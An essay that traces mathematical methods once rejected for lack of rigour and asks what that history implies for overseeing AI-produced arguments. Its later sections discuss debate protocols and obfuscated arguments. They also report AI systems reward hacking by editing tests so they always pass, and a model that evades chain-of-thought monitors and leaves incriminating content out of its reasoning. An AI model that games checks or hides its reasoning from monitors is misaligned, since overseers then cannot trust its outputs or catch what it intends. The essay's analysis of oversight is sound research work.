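Restricting δ to integrals is not enough to avoid contradictions, because the function it multiplies matters too. Let H(x) be 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive. H is constant except for a jump of 1 at zero, so its derivative is δ. Since H takes only the values 0 and 1, H² = H, and differentiating both sides gives 2Hδ = δ. The integral of δ is 1, so the integral of Hδ must be 1/2. But H³ = H as well, and differentiating that gives 3H²δ = δ. Replacing H² with H makes the same integral 1/3.

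In both calculations δ ends up inside an integral, but Dirac's formula does not apply because it requires a continuous function, and H jumps exactly where δ has its spike. Someone who remembered that δ must be inside an integral but forgot the continuity requirement could derive 1/2 = 1/3.

John von Neumann rejected the delta function in his 1932 book on the foundations of quantum mechanics and built the theory without it. In 1945 Laurent Schwartz published the first account of his theory of distributions, which defines δ as the rule that takes a smooth function f and returns f(0), rather than as a function of x. This definition in effect builds in Dirac's restriction on how δ could be used.

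### Heaviside's operators

Oliver Heaviside also combined checking with elimination, though he never stated a rule as tidy as Dirac's. He was an English physicist who left school at 16, worked on a telegraph cable and continued his education on his own. Hunt (2012), in *Oliver Heaviside*, thinks Heaviside probably influenced Dirac, who learned Heaviside's methods while training as an electrical engineer.

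One of Heaviside's examples was a circuit containing a battery, a resistor and a coil, with a switch that closes at time zero. If every quantity in the circuit is set to 1 for simplicity, the current y satisfies

y′ + y = 1, with y(0) = 0,

where y′ is the rate at which y changes. Heaviside wrote p for the instruction "differentiate", so the equation becomes (1 + p)y = 1. He then divided by 1 + p as if it were a number:

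y = 1/(1 + p) applied to 1.

He still had to decide what this meant. Since p differentiates, 1/p ought to integrate, and Heaviside took it to mean integrating from time 0 to time t. Applied to 1 once, twice and three times, it gives t, t²/2 and t³/6. So he expanded the fraction in powers of 1/p:

1/(1 + p) = 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − …

y = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − … = 1 − e^(−t).

Anyone can check this answer without accepting that the division is valid. The derivative of 1 − e^(−t) is e^(−t), and adding the two gives 1, as the equation requires. The current is also 0 at t = 0, as it should be.

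But ordinary algebra allows another expansion, in powers of p:

1/(1 + p) = 1 − p + p² − …

Differentiating the constant 1 gives 0, so for t greater than 0 every term but the first disappears, leaving y = 1. The true current approaches this value in the long run, but it is about 0.632 after one unit of time and 0.993 after five. An engineer can therefore safely use the second expansion to find the steady current, but it gives a badly wrong answer for the current just after the switch closes.

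Substitution distinguishes a correct solution from an incorrect one only if the checker tests both the differential equation and the starting value. The constant y = 1 satisfies the equation, since its derivative is 0 and 0 + 1 = 1, but it fails the requirement that y(0) = 0. A verifier who forgot to check the starting value would accept it.

The terms that disappeared contain the missing information. The battery's voltage jumps from 0 to 1 when the switch closes at time zero, so its derivative is a delta function there rather than zero. The later terms are all spikes of this kind, and dropping them discards everything about how the current starts.

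The first expansion works only when the current starts at zero. If the current starts at 2, the correct solution is 1 + e^(−t), but the same steps still produce 1 − e^(−t). An integral from 0 to t is always zero at t = 0, so 1/p undoes p only for quantities that start at zero. Heaviside mostly avoided this problem by studying circuits in which no current flowed before the switch closed.

He did not announce restrictions like this in advance. McCullough-Benner describes his approach as ad hoc because he used any step that worked and gave it up when it led to a result he knew was wrong. For example, he changed the order of his operators whenever it was convenient, admitted that this was not always valid, and told readers to learn the exceptions by experience. He understood the circuits unusually well, so he noticed when an answer made no physical sense, but a reader without that understanding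 could not tell which steps were safe.

### The Royal Society's refusal

Heaviside became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1891. According to Hunt, the Society at the time would print almost anything a Fellow submitted in its *Proceedings*. It received Heaviside's *On Operators in Physical Mathematics. Part I* on 15 December 1892 and *On operations in physical mathematics. Part 2* on 8 June 1893, and published both. But it sent the third part to a referee, the mathematician William Burnside.

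In a nine-page handwritten report in 1894, Burnside advised against publishing Heaviside's paper. The Society's catalogue entry for *Referee's report by William Burnside* records that he criticised the mathematical method. He also wanted Heaviside to remove a remark about "Quaternian professors" that might cause offence. Heaviside was then in a bitter dispute over whether physicists should use vectors or quaternions, an older system of four-part numbers.

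Strictly speaking, Heaviside withdrew the paper. In *Letter from Oliver Heaviside*, dated 5 September 1894, he wrote that he had heard it was in the archives, that the committee had failed to read it because of an oversight, and that someone now suggested he withdraw it. He took the suggestion to mean that the paper was not worth printing, which he refused to accept, but he preferred to publish elsewhere if the Society would not change its mind. The Royal Society's *The lesser spotted physicist* (2017) quotes him as withdrawing it "with much reluctance".

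Mathematicians in Britain and France knew the operational calculus before Heaviside was born, according to *Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (Cooper, 1952). Cooper calls the popular story, in which Heaviside invented the calculus and mathematicians rejected it for lack of rigour, seriously incorrect. He concludes that Heaviside's use of symbolic methods had nothing to do with the rejection of his work. Hunt attributes the rejection to Heaviside's cavalier handling of divergent series. Hunt's longer 1991 study connects the dispute with the rise at Cambridge of the view that legitimate mathematics must consist of pure deduction, according to a review of the volume that contains it, *Peter Dear (ed.), The literary structure of scientific argument*.

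In the second part, Heaviside set out to reconcile two series for a Bessel function, which describes the vibrations of a drum, among other things. The series in rising powers of the variable converges, while the one in descending powers generally diverges. Heaviside called such series equivalent, but McCullough-Benner notes that he did not define "equivalence" or refer to the new theory of divergent series.

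A referee could fairly object to that, but much of what Heaviside did with these series was sound. In the second volume of his *Electromagnetic Theory* (1899), he recognised which divergent expansions approximated the functions he wanted. He also guessed correctly that the part where a series starts to diverge carries information about the function's exact value.

Another step that upset his contemporaries was to differentiate half a time. The equations for a very long telegraph cable led Heaviside to the square root of p, an instruction that, when carried out twice, differentiates once. He calculated the current at the end of the cable in two ways, once with this symbol and once by treating the cable as the limit of shorter ones. Comparing the answers gave

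√p applied to 1 = 1/√(πt).

Sylvestre Lacroix had published the same result by 1819. Heaviside reached it through a physical example and acknowledged that he had no formal proof that every other method would give the same answer. McCullough-Benner knows of no credible challenge to Heaviside's physical results.

Whether the refusal was a false rejection depends on how much repair the argument needed. Poincaré had published the central definition for divergent series eight years earlier, so an expert who knew his paper could have told Heaviside what was missing. Heegner's case was similar, since the necessary material was already in Weber's book. But Poincaré's definition alone did not justify Heaviside's conversions from one series to another. In 1926 the American engineer and mathematician John Carson still thought that nobody could state in general how the expansions represented the solutions,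 and that each problem needed its own investigation. Burnside was probably right that the paper as written did not prove its claims, but the Society probably lost some correct mathematics by declining it.

### What Bromwich and Carson supplied

Thomas Bromwich, a Cambridge-trained mathematician, showed in 1916 how to replace Heaviside's operator expressions with integrals over complex numbers. Carson soon afterwards found a formula that is easier to apply to the circuit above. If H(p) is the operator expression and y(t) is the answer, then

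H(p)/p = ∫ y(t) e^(−pt) dt,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and p is now an ordinary positive number. In the example H(p) is 1/(1 + p), so the left-hand side is 1/(p(1 + p)). Putting y = 1 − e^(−t) on the right gives 1/p − 1/(1 + p), which is the same thing. Putting y = 1 gives only 1/p. The two expressions approach each other in ratio as p becomes small, which is when late times dominate the integral, so the formula also explains why the second expansion got the long-run current right.

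Heaviside had checked each answer against what he knew about the circuit. After Bromwich and Carson, a user could check any answer of this type by a general procedure and find out when the formal steps were valid. *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus* (1930), a Bell Labs paper, says that thirteen years of work, beginning with Bromwich and the German engineer K. W. Wagner, had put the calculus on a "quite secure and logical foundation". Lützen (1979) distinguishes this line of work from a later, purely algebraic one that led to Jan Mikusiński's theory. Problems in the operational calculus also helped to inspire Schwartz's distributions, which finally gave a meaning to the spikes at time zero.

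The people who made Heaviside's operators rigorous kept using the unrigorous version. After two and a half years of war work, Bromwich returned to the subject and found operators easier to use than his own complex integrals, which he moved into footnotes. He told Heaviside this in a letter in 1919. Heaviside was pleased, but replied that he "never could stomach" the integrals and that Bromwich should leave out the footnotes too. Harold Jeffreys, a harsh critic of Heaviside's lack of rigour, wrote in 1927 that operators often gave in one page an answer that took five pages by ordinary methods. He thought the shorter calculation could also be more reliable, because people make mistakes in long ones.

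### How long the foundations took

| Method | Prominent rejection | Rigorous foundation | Interval | Who used it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimals | 1734, George Berkeley's *The Analyst* | 1961, Abraham Robinson | 227 years | Most mathematicians until the nineteenth century; physicists and engineers throughout |
| Divergent series | 1826, Abel's letter | 1886, Poincaré and Stieltjes | 60 years | Cauchy, Stokes, astronomers |
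| Operational calculus | 1894, refusal of Heaviside's third part | 1916, Bromwich | 22 years | Heaviside, electrical engineers |
| Delta function | 1932, von Neumann's book | 1945, Schwartz | 13 years | Dirac and other quantum physicists |

These intervals depend heavily on the choice of dates. Cauchy and Karl Weierstrass rebuilt the calculus on limits during the nineteenth century, so its results were secure long before Robinson showed that infinitesimals themselves could be made rigorous. The date for divergent series applies to their use as approximations, while the theory of assigning them sums developed separately. The operational calculus fits the table poorly because the referee objected mainly to the series. The table lists only methods that somebody eventually justified, so it is limited evidence about unfamiliar methods in general.

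None of these rejections was a complete ban. Davison reports that French mathematicians tended to follow Cauchy in rejecting divergent series, while British and German ones used them more freely. Stokes could publish calculations that a stricter colleague in Paris might have avoided. Engineers had even less reason to wait for a justification. In *The Heaviside Operational Calculus*, Carson (1926) praised the method's "remarkable directness, simplicity and power" in problems of electrical transmission. Stokes and the engineers could usually test their results by measuring a wavelength or a current, which pure mathematicians could not do.

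### Writing the assumption into the theorem

Pure mathematicians can also use a statement they cannot prove by making it a condition of a theorem. The best-known condition is the Riemann hypothesis, Riemann's 1859 conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, lie on a single line. In 1901 Helge von Koch proved that if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never wrong by more than a fixed multiple of √x log x. His theorem is proved, but it doesn't establish that the error is actually that small, because the hypothesis remains unproved.

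When mathematicians state the unproved assumption behind a result, later readers know what to withdraw if the assumption fails and what to work on if they want to remove it. In 1976 Gary Miller gave a fast (polynomial-time) test for whether a number is prime that is certain to work if an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found another polynomial-time test that needs no such assumption. Until then, people could use Miller's test knowing what its guarantee depended on.

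Sometimes a result first proved by assuming a hypothesis turns out to be true without it. Erich Hecke showed that the class numbers in Gauss's problem grow without limit if a generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. In 1933 and 1934 Max Deuring, Louis Mordell and Hans Heilbronn worked out what follows if it is false, and Heilbronn completed the proof that the class numbers grow without limit in that case too. But the argument gave no way to calculate how far one must look, so Heilbronn and Linfoot could not exclude the possible tenth system that Stark later searched for.

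Stating a theorem conditionally protects only against assumptions the author notices. An author who unknowingly relies on an unproved lemma will wrongly present the theorem as unconditional. Readers can make the opposite mistake, as Heegner's critics did when they thought his class number proof depended on Weber's conjecture. A paper that cites a conditional theorem can also omit the condition. If the assumption is false, a conditional theorem remains true but may be useless. If the Lean proof that Anthropic announced in November 2026 stands, it would remove the condition from theorems like von Koch's, but a proof of Riemann's original hypothesis alone would not make Miller's theorem unconditional.

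### Labelling work as unproved

Some speculative work depends on too many unproved steps to list them all as conditions. In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn proposed labelling such work "theoretical mathematics", in an article with that title. Physicists such as Edward Witten were producing striking mathematical predictions without proofs, and mathematicians were unsure how to treat them. Jaffe and Quinn compared speculation in mathematics to theoretical physics and proof to experiment. They argued that both were valuable, but that readers had to know which they were reading.

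Jaffe and Quinn recommended that mathematicians without a proof write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and preferably signal in the title or abstract that the work was speculative. They also thought a large share of the credit should go to whoever later supplied the proof. Otherwise, they warned, a subject could stall, because nobody would spend years proving a result that everyone already attributed to somebody else. Younger mathematicians would be especially vulnerable, since they might build on claims without knowing which were reliable.

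Jaffe and Quinn gave the Italian school of algebraic geometry as one example. It produced brilliant work around 1900 but later relied so much on intuition that true and false theorems became hard to tell apart. Another example was William Thurston's geometrisation theorem, a far-reaching result about a large class of three-dimensional spaces. Thurston had announced it without publishing a full proof, which they thought had become an obstacle to other researchers.

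The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed a collection of replies to Jaffe and Quinn's article in 1994. Michael Atiyah agreed with parts of the article but disliked its authoritarian tone. He thought new ideas were bound to be as dubious in their creative phase as they had been in earlier great periods, and that too much insistence on rigour could stifle them. Benoit Mandelbrot was far more hostile and accused Jaffe and Quinn of wanting to police other people's work.

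Thurston replied in an essay, "On proof and progress in mathematics". He recalled proving a series of theorems in the 1970s about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and writing them up in the conventional style. Other mathematicians then left the field. Some believed he would soon solve its remaining problems, and newcomers found the papers hard to understand. When he worked on geometrisation, he deliberately spent his time on lectures, notes and tools to help others think in the new way. He believed he had a complete proof, and many people learned enough from him to prove further results.

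Jaffe and Quinn disagreed with Thurston mainly about what mathematicians owe one another. They thought a mathematician who claims a result owes others the proof, because leaving it unpublished blocks their work. Thurston thought his first duty was to spread understanding. His experience with foliations is good evidence that a full written proof can also drive people out of a field. But it is a much stronger objection to Jaffe and Quinn's views on credit than to their label, since Thurston could have lectured just as freely about a result marked "proof not yet published".

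A more serious weakness of labels is that authors may not realize their work needs one. Many of the Italian geometers sincerely believed that they had proofs, so they would not have marked their false theorems as speculative. Labels work better for authors who know what they have not proved and are willing to say so. Heaviside was one of them, at least in his account of half-differentiation, but his only choices in 1894 were to withdraw his paper or leave it in the archives.

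## Whether the historical lesson carries over to AI

The argument from the history of mathematics to the oversight of AI has four premises:

1. Mathematicians barred some methods for lack of rigour that later generations found to be sound.
2. A verifier that insists on the accepted form will therefore reject some correct arguments.
3. AI systems will produce correct arguments in unfamiliar forms.
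4. The overseer of an AI system is in much the same position as the mathematicians who judged those earlier methods.

If all four claims are true, overseers should not require arguments to take familiar forms. Each claim is partly true, but AI systems differ from Heaviside and Dirac in ways that support only a weaker conclusion.

### What the later foundations justified

When mathematicians made a distrusted method rigorous, they often replaced the original reasoning instead of confirming it. For example, early users of the calculus worked out how fast x² grows by increasing x by an infinitesimal amount dx and dividing:

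((x + dx)² − x²)/dx = 2x + dx.

They then dropped the dx and gave the answer as 2x. Berkeley objected in 1734 that dx can't be nonzero when one divides by it and zero when one drops it. Robinson's theory of 1961 keeps the division but changes the last step. In his version, 2x + dx never equals 2x, and he defines the rate of growth as the ordinary number infinitely close to 2x + dx.

Berkeley was right that the argument for calculus, as written, was flawed. Robinson needed tools from twentieth-century logic to repair it, and no specialist in 1734 could have supplied them. If a false rejection requires an argument that is correct, or that a competent specialist could repair, then Berkeley's objection was not a false rejection, even though calculus went on giving right answers for two centuries. Schwartz likewise replaced Dirac's impossible function with a rule that assigns a number to each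 test function, and Bromwich replaced Heaviside's operators with integrals that Heaviside disliked.

Sometimes the later proof justified the exact step the author had taken. In 1889 Guido Castelnuovo, a leader of the Italian school of algebraic geometry, solved a difficult counting problem about curves by letting a curve break up into simpler pieces and assuming that the number of solutions stayed the same. He admitted relying more on intuition than on mathematical reasoning, as De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022) recount in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*. He thought that using an unproved principle helped science as long as the author stated what he assumed and what he proved. Felix Klein proved the principle using topology in 1892, and Francesco Severi proved it using algebra in 1921.

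Castelnuovo's argument survived intact because he had isolated the weak step, so later mathematicians knew what to prove. In most barred methods, the weak steps were less clearly isolated. The history therefore supports the claim that a method which keeps giving right answers probably contains an idea worth recovering, but it doesn't show that the barred arguments were correct as written.

### Missing cases and the Italian school

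A verifier that accepts only familiar forms of argument will reject every correct argument in an unfamiliar form, so the second premise is true almost by definition. To base policy on it, an overseer also needs to know how many unfamiliar arguments are correct, and the history of mathematics is a poor source for that number.

Suppose that mathematicians barred 100 methods over the centuries, that 10 were sound, and that somebody eventually justified 4 of those 10. Historians will write about the 4. If 60 of the 100 had been sound and somebody had justified the same 4, the history books would be identical. They would leave out 90 unsound methods and 6 sound ones in the first case, and 40 unsound methods and 56 sound ones in the second. An overseer therefore cannot tell from the familiar stories which case is closer to the truth.

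Bans that worked out well get less attention. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine proposed solutions to three ancient problems (squaring the circle, trisecting the angle and doubling the cube) or any machine claimed to run perpetually. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle or double the cube, and Ferdinand von Lindemann's work of 1882 showed that they cannot square the circle either. The Academy's ban therefore excluded no correct ruler-and-compass solutions to these problems.

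The Italian school is the best-known example of the damage that leniency can do. Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques classified algebraic surfaces, which are surfaces defined by polynomial equations, and their classification was a major achievement of the period. In 1928 Castelnuovo described how they had worked. They constructed many surfaces in the abstract and sorted them into two groups, the well-behaved and the troublesome. They guessed properties that ought to hold in both groups, tested the guesses on new examples, and looked for a proof only after that.

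Enriques did not always feel that he needed a proof. He and his student Fabio Conforto had tried in vain to prove a certain statement, and Conforto told him on a walk that he could not see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a windowsill and said that Conforto might as well tell him he couldn't see the dog. The statement went into their book on rational surfaces, and in 1947 Conforto thought it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

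Severi was a powerful geometer too, but some of his claims were false. In 1946 he asserted that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. In 1996 Wolf Barth constructed a surface of degree six with 65. De Toffoli and Fontanari write that false statements were a particular problem late in Severi's career, and that errors in the school's publications often went unnoticed because readers could not follow the arguments step by step.

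The leaders of the school disagreed about rigour. In 1934 Enriques reviewed a textbook by Severi and criticised it for being too rigorous about a particular criterion. Severi replied by criticising Enriques's lectures for not being rigorous enough about the same criterion (Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo, *Francesco Severi*, 2018). An outsider deciding which of their theorems to trust could hardly have relied on the experts' sense of what counted as a proof.

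A strict verifier in the 1930s would have rejected much of the classification of surfaces, which David Mumford and others later put on modern foundations, but a lenient one in the 1940s would have accepted the false limit of 52 nodes. The Italian geometers had weaker checks than Stokes or Heaviside. Stokes could compare his numbers with a laboratory measurement, and Heaviside could substitute his answer back into the equation. The Italians tested their guesses on new examples, but they often relied on the same geometric intuition to interpret those examples.

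### New ideas and unreadable writing

AI systems have produced proofs that hardly anyone can read, but this is only weak evidence that they produce arguments in forms as unfamiliar as Heaviside's. Heaviside's readers could follow his steps but objected that the steps were unjustified. The AI proofs released in the autumn of 2026, however, have been hard to follow mostly because they are long and poorly explained.

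There are still reasons to expect AI systems to have new concepts. Barnes and Christiano (2020) point out in *Debate update* that experts are often justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write down an argument a layperson could check. Experts' concepts make their reasoning short, and they trust those concepts partly from long experience. A trained model may have useful concepts of its own and may be unable to translate them into steps a person would recognise.

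Barnes gives an example from Christiano in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about training AI systems to argue with each other. A system might learn to translate between two languages from large amounts of text in each, without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. It could then translate a new sentence correctly, but someone who knew only one of the languages would have no short argument to check, because the evidence for the translation is that it fits with an enormous number of other sentences.

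That is an unfamiliar form of justification, though it is nothing like a proof. AI systems will probably offer much correct reasoning of this kind about science, engineering and language. There was still little evidence in November 2026 that they would do so in mathematics.

### Arguments selected to pass a check

Heaviside wanted journals to accept his papers, but he chose which steps to keep by whether they gave the right answer for a circuit, not by whether a referee would accept them. His mistakes came from gaps in his understanding and were no more likely to occur in places Burnside wasn't checking.

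Developers train AI systems on verifiers' verdicts over very many attempts, and the training favours whatever the verifiers accept. A laboratory can also generate many arguments for the same claim and publish the one its checker accepted. Barnes and Christiano worry that, on questions where nobody knows the true answer, almost any reward scheme will favour the answer that sounds plausible to the supervisor over the one best supported by the evidence available to the model.

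*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass instead of writing a program that works. In some cases the models went on to behave dishonestly outside programming. Although a program is not a proof and a careful overseer would lock the tests, these systems passed the check without doing the task, which has no parallel in Heaviside's career.

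Selection can also make an argument's unfamiliarity a reason to suspect an error. Suppose a verifier is good at spotting errors in familiar steps and bad at spotting them in unfamiliar ones. If training or selection rewards passing this verifier, the wrong arguments that pass will tend to be unfamiliar, because the verifier catches the others. Strange notation in a paper by Heaviside gave a referee little reason to suspect a hidden mistake, but the strange part of an argument selected for passing is a sensible place to look for one.

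How much this matters depends on the verifier and on how strongly AI systems have been selected to pass it. A physical measurement that played no part in training is as good a check on an AI system's answer as it was on Stokes's. A human reader's feeling of being convinced is a much worse check, because the system may have been trained extensively to produce that feeling.

### Obfuscated arguments

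The danger is easiest to see in research on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the other picks a claim to challenge. They keep breaking down the challenged claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to decide. The three researchers hoped that a judge could settle a very large argument by following a single path through it.

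Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal flaw that nobody could locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater picks supporting claims that are each likely to be true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. With enough of these claims, a wrong answer will rest on several false ones, and even the dishonest debater doesn't know which.

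They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can choose some number X and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one claim must be false. If an honest opponent could always identify which one, they could find a factor by repeating the process, which is too hard for either side. So the opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the long proof that the quick test is reliable.

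Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably tell the two arguments apart here, because a search for factors looks different from a proof about a test. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates. The honest arguments were also long. In each of two examples, Barnes and Christiano wrote out around 30 claims and had still covered less than half of the argument. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 74%.

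Spot checks don't help a judge much in telling the honest argument from the dishonest one, because almost every step in the dishonest one is correct too. If one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

The judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting every long argument that depends on all its steps, but this would also reject many sound arguments, including nearly all long mathematical proofs. Barnes wrote in 2025 that she had always thought of obfuscation as a problem of completeness, meaning the ability to accept correct claims. The difficulty is rejecting arguments that might be obfuscated without also rejecting the honest ones, and nobody had a way to do this in 2020.

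*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before using debate to argue that a system is safe. One of its key assumptions is that there is a form of debate in which obfuscated arguments do not win.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a form. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim that she thinks he has misjudged, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. A human judge decides the last and smallest claim. Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

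Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose she offers 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. The one Alice chooses is almost certainly true, so Bob is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw among 100 further subclaims, his error shrinks to about one in 10,000. Her score depends on the size of his errors, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

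The guarantee depends on Bob having access to whatever Alice knows, for instance because both are copies of the same model. Irving says in the discussion under the 2025 post that a much stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

Bob could also use these tactics against an honest Alice. If her argument has 100 steps that must all hold, he can give each a 99% chance of being true and make the conclusion look doubtful, although every step is true. He is only slightly wrong about each step, so she has little to gain by challenging him on any one of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest Alice can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

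Suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug show it to be effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be flawed. The conclusion can therefore flip with certainty only if each favourable study has at least a one in four chance of being flawed, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000. If exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, then every step has a 99.9% chance of being true, but the proof certainly fails.

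Under these rules, an honest Alice who has only unstable arguments loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol rules out some "delicate, yet correct arguments" because it cannot tell them from false arguments of the same kind. The protocol relies on stability to be useful, but it is safe without it. Alice needs only one stable version of her argument, however many unstable ones exist. She may find one if she has plenty of independent evidence, but it is an open question how often real problems provide such evidence.

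Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscation. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any proof that needs all its steps, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had started from. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

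In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each one. If Alice lies about the drug, she must wrongly call at least a sixth of all the studies favourable. She calls two-thirds of the studies favourable, so a random pick from those will find a lie at least a quarter of the time.

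If the argument has three levels like this, a single debate catches her with probability at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, so running 300 debates catches her with probability above 99%. With 99 studies at every level, a judge who checked everything would have to make 970,299 decisions. The new protocol's guarantee also holds for each individual question, whereas the earlier protocol's held only on average over many questions.

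Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules could do much better if the protocol can consult human judgement but has no knowledge of how that judgement works. The number of judgements must grow by a factor of roughly ρ with each level. A fragile argument therefore needs nearly as many judgements as checking every step would. An overseer who can't make that many has to reject the argument, ask for a sturdier one, or find a different kind of verifier.

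None of this helps if the judge has a consistent prejudice. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the 2025 post, asked what happens when people systematically misjudge certain claims. Irving agreed that this was a big issue, because debate is a quick way to estimate what a vast number of human judgements would add up to, and those judgements would be wrong. A judge who distrusts every unfamiliar concept has this kind of bias, so even an honest debater with a stable argument would lose.

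The main theorem in an earlier preprint on prover–estimator debate was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by changing the definition, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors. The main idea survived the mistake, as it did in de Branges's manuscript. The acknowledgements thank the proof assistant Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

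### Asking for another form

An overseer can ask an AI system to restate an argument in standard terms, formalise it, or answer questions about any step, and the system can often do so within hours. Burnside could hardly have asked Heaviside to rework his paper so quickly or in so many ways. If AI systems can do this, a verifier that insists on a familiar form will usually delay a sound argument rather than lose it, and the historical comparison overstates the harm of strictness.

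Failure to restate an argument is stronger evidence against it when the author is an AI. Heaviside might have declined to rewrite a paper because he was busy, stubborn or offended. If a capable AI system spends days trying to restate its argument and keeps failing, the overseer has some reason to think the argument is flawed.

But restating an argument in a familiar form is not always practical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when an AI system can judge a short version. In other cases the familiar form may not exist yet. Nobody in 1930 could have turned Dirac's calculations into standard mathematics without first inventing something like Schwartz's theory. A future AI system might invent the necessary theory in less than the 13 years that mathematicians needed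 after von Neumann's book, but an overseer can't count on it.

Questioning the system has its own risks, because a fluent adviser may be persuasive when it is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges heard either two debaters or a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judges were less accurate with the single adviser. When the advisers were human, many of the errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. The paper therefore proposes that people should accept an answer based only on whether it passes specific checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. Eloquence would then help an answer get accepted only if it led to a check that the answer passed.

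### Readable reasoning as evidence of aims

Overseers of AI systems also have a reason to want readable reasoning that is unrelated to whether the argument is correct. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who reads it can sometimes see what the system is trying to do, for instance that it means to get around a restriction instead of doing the task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several rival laboratories and safety organisations, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. The Royal Society did not have this reason to want readable papers from Heaviside, because it did not need to check whether he was working against it.

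A correct argument does not reveal the aims of whoever produced it. A system choosing between two sound designs for a computer network could pick the one that will later give it more access, and justify the choice using only true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the related point that debaters can follow the rules and say only honest things while pursuing some other objective, such as passing on information they should not disclose.

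A chain of thought has to be both readable and complete to be useful for this, because familiar prose can be easy to follow and still leave out an essential step. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure whether a person can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. They found both to be high in several leading models, but warned that their method does not test models that deliberately try to evade monitoring.

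More recent evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI says that preserving the ability to monitor reasoning remains a core goal, but it also needs methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

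A model's design may make its reasoning harder to check. Astra reportedly uses a looped architecture, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might take this approach further, until people could no longer read any of their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

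Demanding a familiar style is a poor way to protect this kind of evidence. If developers penalise a system whenever its reasoning looks odd, they train it to produce reasoning that looks normal, which is of little use to a monitor. An overseer who wants to know a system's aims needs to see its actual reasoning, however messy. The polished final argument can take a different form and go to a different verifier.

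### The conclusion that survives

The history of mathematics is good evidence that an unfamiliar form is not enough to show that an argument is wrong. It is much weaker evidence for relying on unfamiliar arguments. An overseer can reasonably refuse to rely on one until it passes a check that the AI system could not tune its output to, or until the system produces a version that a trusted verifier can examine. Until then, the overseer should record the argument as unchecked, because an overseer who marks it as wrong will probably never ask for a version that can be checked.

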